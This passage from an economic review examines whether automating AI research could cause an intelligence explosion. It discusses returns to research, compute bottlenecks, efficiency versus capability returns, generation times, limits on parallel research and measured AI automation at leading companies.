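Ho and Whitfill show that if computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and ρ is 0, then 1 percent more researchers raises effort by only a third of a percent, so progress accelerates only if r/3 is above 1. Dividing by 3 reduces their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, the one for computer vision to 0.42, and the OpenAI figure to 0.32, all well below 1.

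This correction may be too large, because better software can reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers need only half as much computing power to train a model, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs to research then double, and the original condition of r above 1 applies again. But this holds only if experiments can stay small. If a useful experiment needs a fixed fraction of the computing power used to train the largest models, better software improves the model each experiment produces without allowing more experiments.

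Chan and colleagues consider this question unsettled. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in very large models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from small training runs to much larger ones.

The available data don't settle whether researchers can make up for a lack of computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, researchers could do so readily, but in another, which accounted for the need to scale experiments with the largest models, they hardly could. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. This would be far more informative than another estimate from a period when staff and computing power grew together.

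### More AI researchers and more capable ones

The equation with a single A treats a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Following Aghion and colleagues, Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and distinguishes progress in efficiency (how much research AI does with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform) from progress in capability (the share of tasks it can perform).

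Progress accelerates in this model only if AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a company spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so its total research effort can't exceed what its human researchers and a fixed number of automated ones can supply.

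Tadepalli defines a separate r for efficiency and for capability, and both have to be above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human tasks doubles for the same doubling of effort. That limit is the research effort a company would have if AI labour were unlimited. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about bottlenecks, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.64, halving the share of tasks left to people raises the limit almost sixfold.

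To estimate efficiency returns, Tadepalli combines four measures of progress and compares them with staff growth at leading AI companies, which is about 2.4-fold a year. The last column of the table gives the r that each measure alone would imply.

| What the measure tracks | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run a model that reaches a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
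| Computing power to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Computing power to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Gains in training language models that don't depend on their size | 1.1 times | 0.1 |

The combined estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent range of 0.45 to 2.52. The first measure is the most relevant because the number of automated researchers depends on the cost of running a model, not the cost of training one. However, it covers only a small set of open models over a short period.

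The last measure comes from researchers who retrained older kinds of language models with and without later improvements. They accounted for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it depended on training larger models. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. Progress with a fixed number of chips could therefore be much slower than in the past. An r of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic, though, because companies already have enough chips for large training runs, where new algorithms of this kind would bring large gains.

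Tadepalli estimates an AI system's capability from how long people take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. According to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he infers that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work still left to people. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22. The inference from tasks to research is fragile because the 96 tasks may not resemble the work of an AI laboratory, especially its longest projects.

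Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. In another 37 percent only capability improved fast enough, in 7 percent only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7 percent neither did. He warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, so the true chance could be much lower if experiments are the bottleneck. The more useful result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing efficiency's growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing all the other inputs together would.

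### The time each round of improvement takes

In Tadepalli's model, meeting both conditions sends A to infinity in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this does not follow from acceleration alone. It also depends on the form of the equation and on the generation time, which is how long one AI system takes to produce an improved successor. (Ord uses r for 1 + λ − β, which is a different quantity from λ/β but passes 1 at the same point.)

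If each generation takes at least a fixed amount of time, only a limited number can appear by any given date, so A stays finite even if the improvement factor rises with each generation. A can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes growth in which the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. The number of digits in A then grows exponentially, so progress keeps accelerating, but A never becomes infinite.

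Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, each three-month generation of models is about 1.6 times as efficient as the last. For progress to be ten times as fast with the same generation time, each generation would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last. Companies could shorten the cycle by improving existing models without retraining them from scratch, but nobody knows how much they can improve models this way.

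Ord agrees that growth could be explosive for a while before such limits take hold. He adds that most of these equations describe an "efficiency explosion", because A measures how efficiently AI works. AI systems could use some of their effort to become more intelligent instead, so he regards the models as something of a lower bound on what might happen.

### How many researchers can work at once

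A company that automated its research could increase its research workforce far beyond anything in the historical data. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could support about 20 million automated researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's systems.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that past data can't show what a very large number of researchers would achieve together. The usual equation accounts for duplicated work through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would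 have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or machines can use at once. Better simulations and better tools for dividing and coordinating research can raise this limit. In the past, research effort may have grown slowly enough for the limit to keep up, so an r above 1 estimated from past data would not show whether the limit would matter after automation. There are three cases.

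| How fast the limit rises | What happens if the usual estimate of r is above 1 |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Progress explodes as in the usual model |
| Faster than technology, but more slowly than research effort | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but does not keep accelerating |

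If r is below 1, progress does not explode in any of these cases, so the objection weakens only the evidence for an explosion.

Some steps in AI research must happen in sequence, since each stage of a training run depends on the one before. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one AI system share the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. But automated researchers can share everything they know immediately, and companies could deliberately make them more varied than human researchers. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from these advantages, but the limit would still have to keep rising afterwards.

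He proposes measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Because every group would start from the same knowledge, differences in their progress would reflect how well they work in parallel rather than how much harder later ideas are to find. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the limit can rise. The experiment is better suited than historical data to separating λ from β. But a small model trains quickly, so the results could understate the delays in research that depends on months-long training runs.

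### Measured speed-ups inside AI companies

AI companies have published figures on how much of their own work AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

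These figures measure how much research is automated, not how much faster it has become. If AI does 26 percent of research tasks and ρ is −1, even unlimited AI labour on those tasks would raise effective research effort by a factor of only 1/0.74², or about 1.8. The actual gain could be smaller, since AI labour is limited and people have to check its work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, come closer to measuring the feedback from AI progress to AI research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. They calculate that progress can sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since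 coding agents became available. This is well below the threshold: over ten points, it would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with 4.0 at 15 percent per point. However, they find ample evidence that the gain per point has been increasing.

The 9 percent figure measures how much more work researchers currently get done with AI. It does not measure r, which depends on how much that extra work improves software. To learn about r, companies would have to compare the growth of algorithmic efficiency before and after the speed-up and account for changes in staff and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish this kind of information, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

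Automation also makes r harder to estimate. Tadepalli uses staff growth as a proxy for growth in research effort, which is reasonable for years when AI did little of the work. Once AI does a quarter of it, counting only people understates how fast effort is growing and makes r look too high. So faster software progress in 2026 would not by itself be evidence of high returns to research.

### From software to the wider economy

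A high r for software would not make ideas easier to find in medicine, energy or construction. In those fields, an explosion in software would at first amount to a large increase in the supply of researchers. At φ = −2.1, even a hundredfold increase in research effort would raise the long-run level of technology by a factor of only about 4.4, and the gain would be much smaller if people still had to do half of all research tasks.

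Software could also contribute to the wider feedback loop between sectors. The earlier calculation assumed that β for software was 1. When λ = 1, this is the same as r = 1, which lies within most of the ranges above. If scarce computing power reduced r to 0.4, the total for the simulation that reached a singularity within six years would fall from 1.33 to 0.73. Growth would then not explode unless machines took over more work elsewhere.

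Cunningham and colleagues also raise the possibility that AI systems might become much better at improving AI software without becoming much better at other valuable work. AI agents can quickly test whether a change to an algorithm helps. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback from the physical world. Companies might also keep most of their automated researchers working on AI because a lead over competitors is so valuable. Ho and Whitfill warn that AI could then advance very rapidly before most of the world noticed.

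Trammell and Korinek think machines that can do every job are possible. An explosion in software could still bring them closer, but developing them would require experiments in the physical world.
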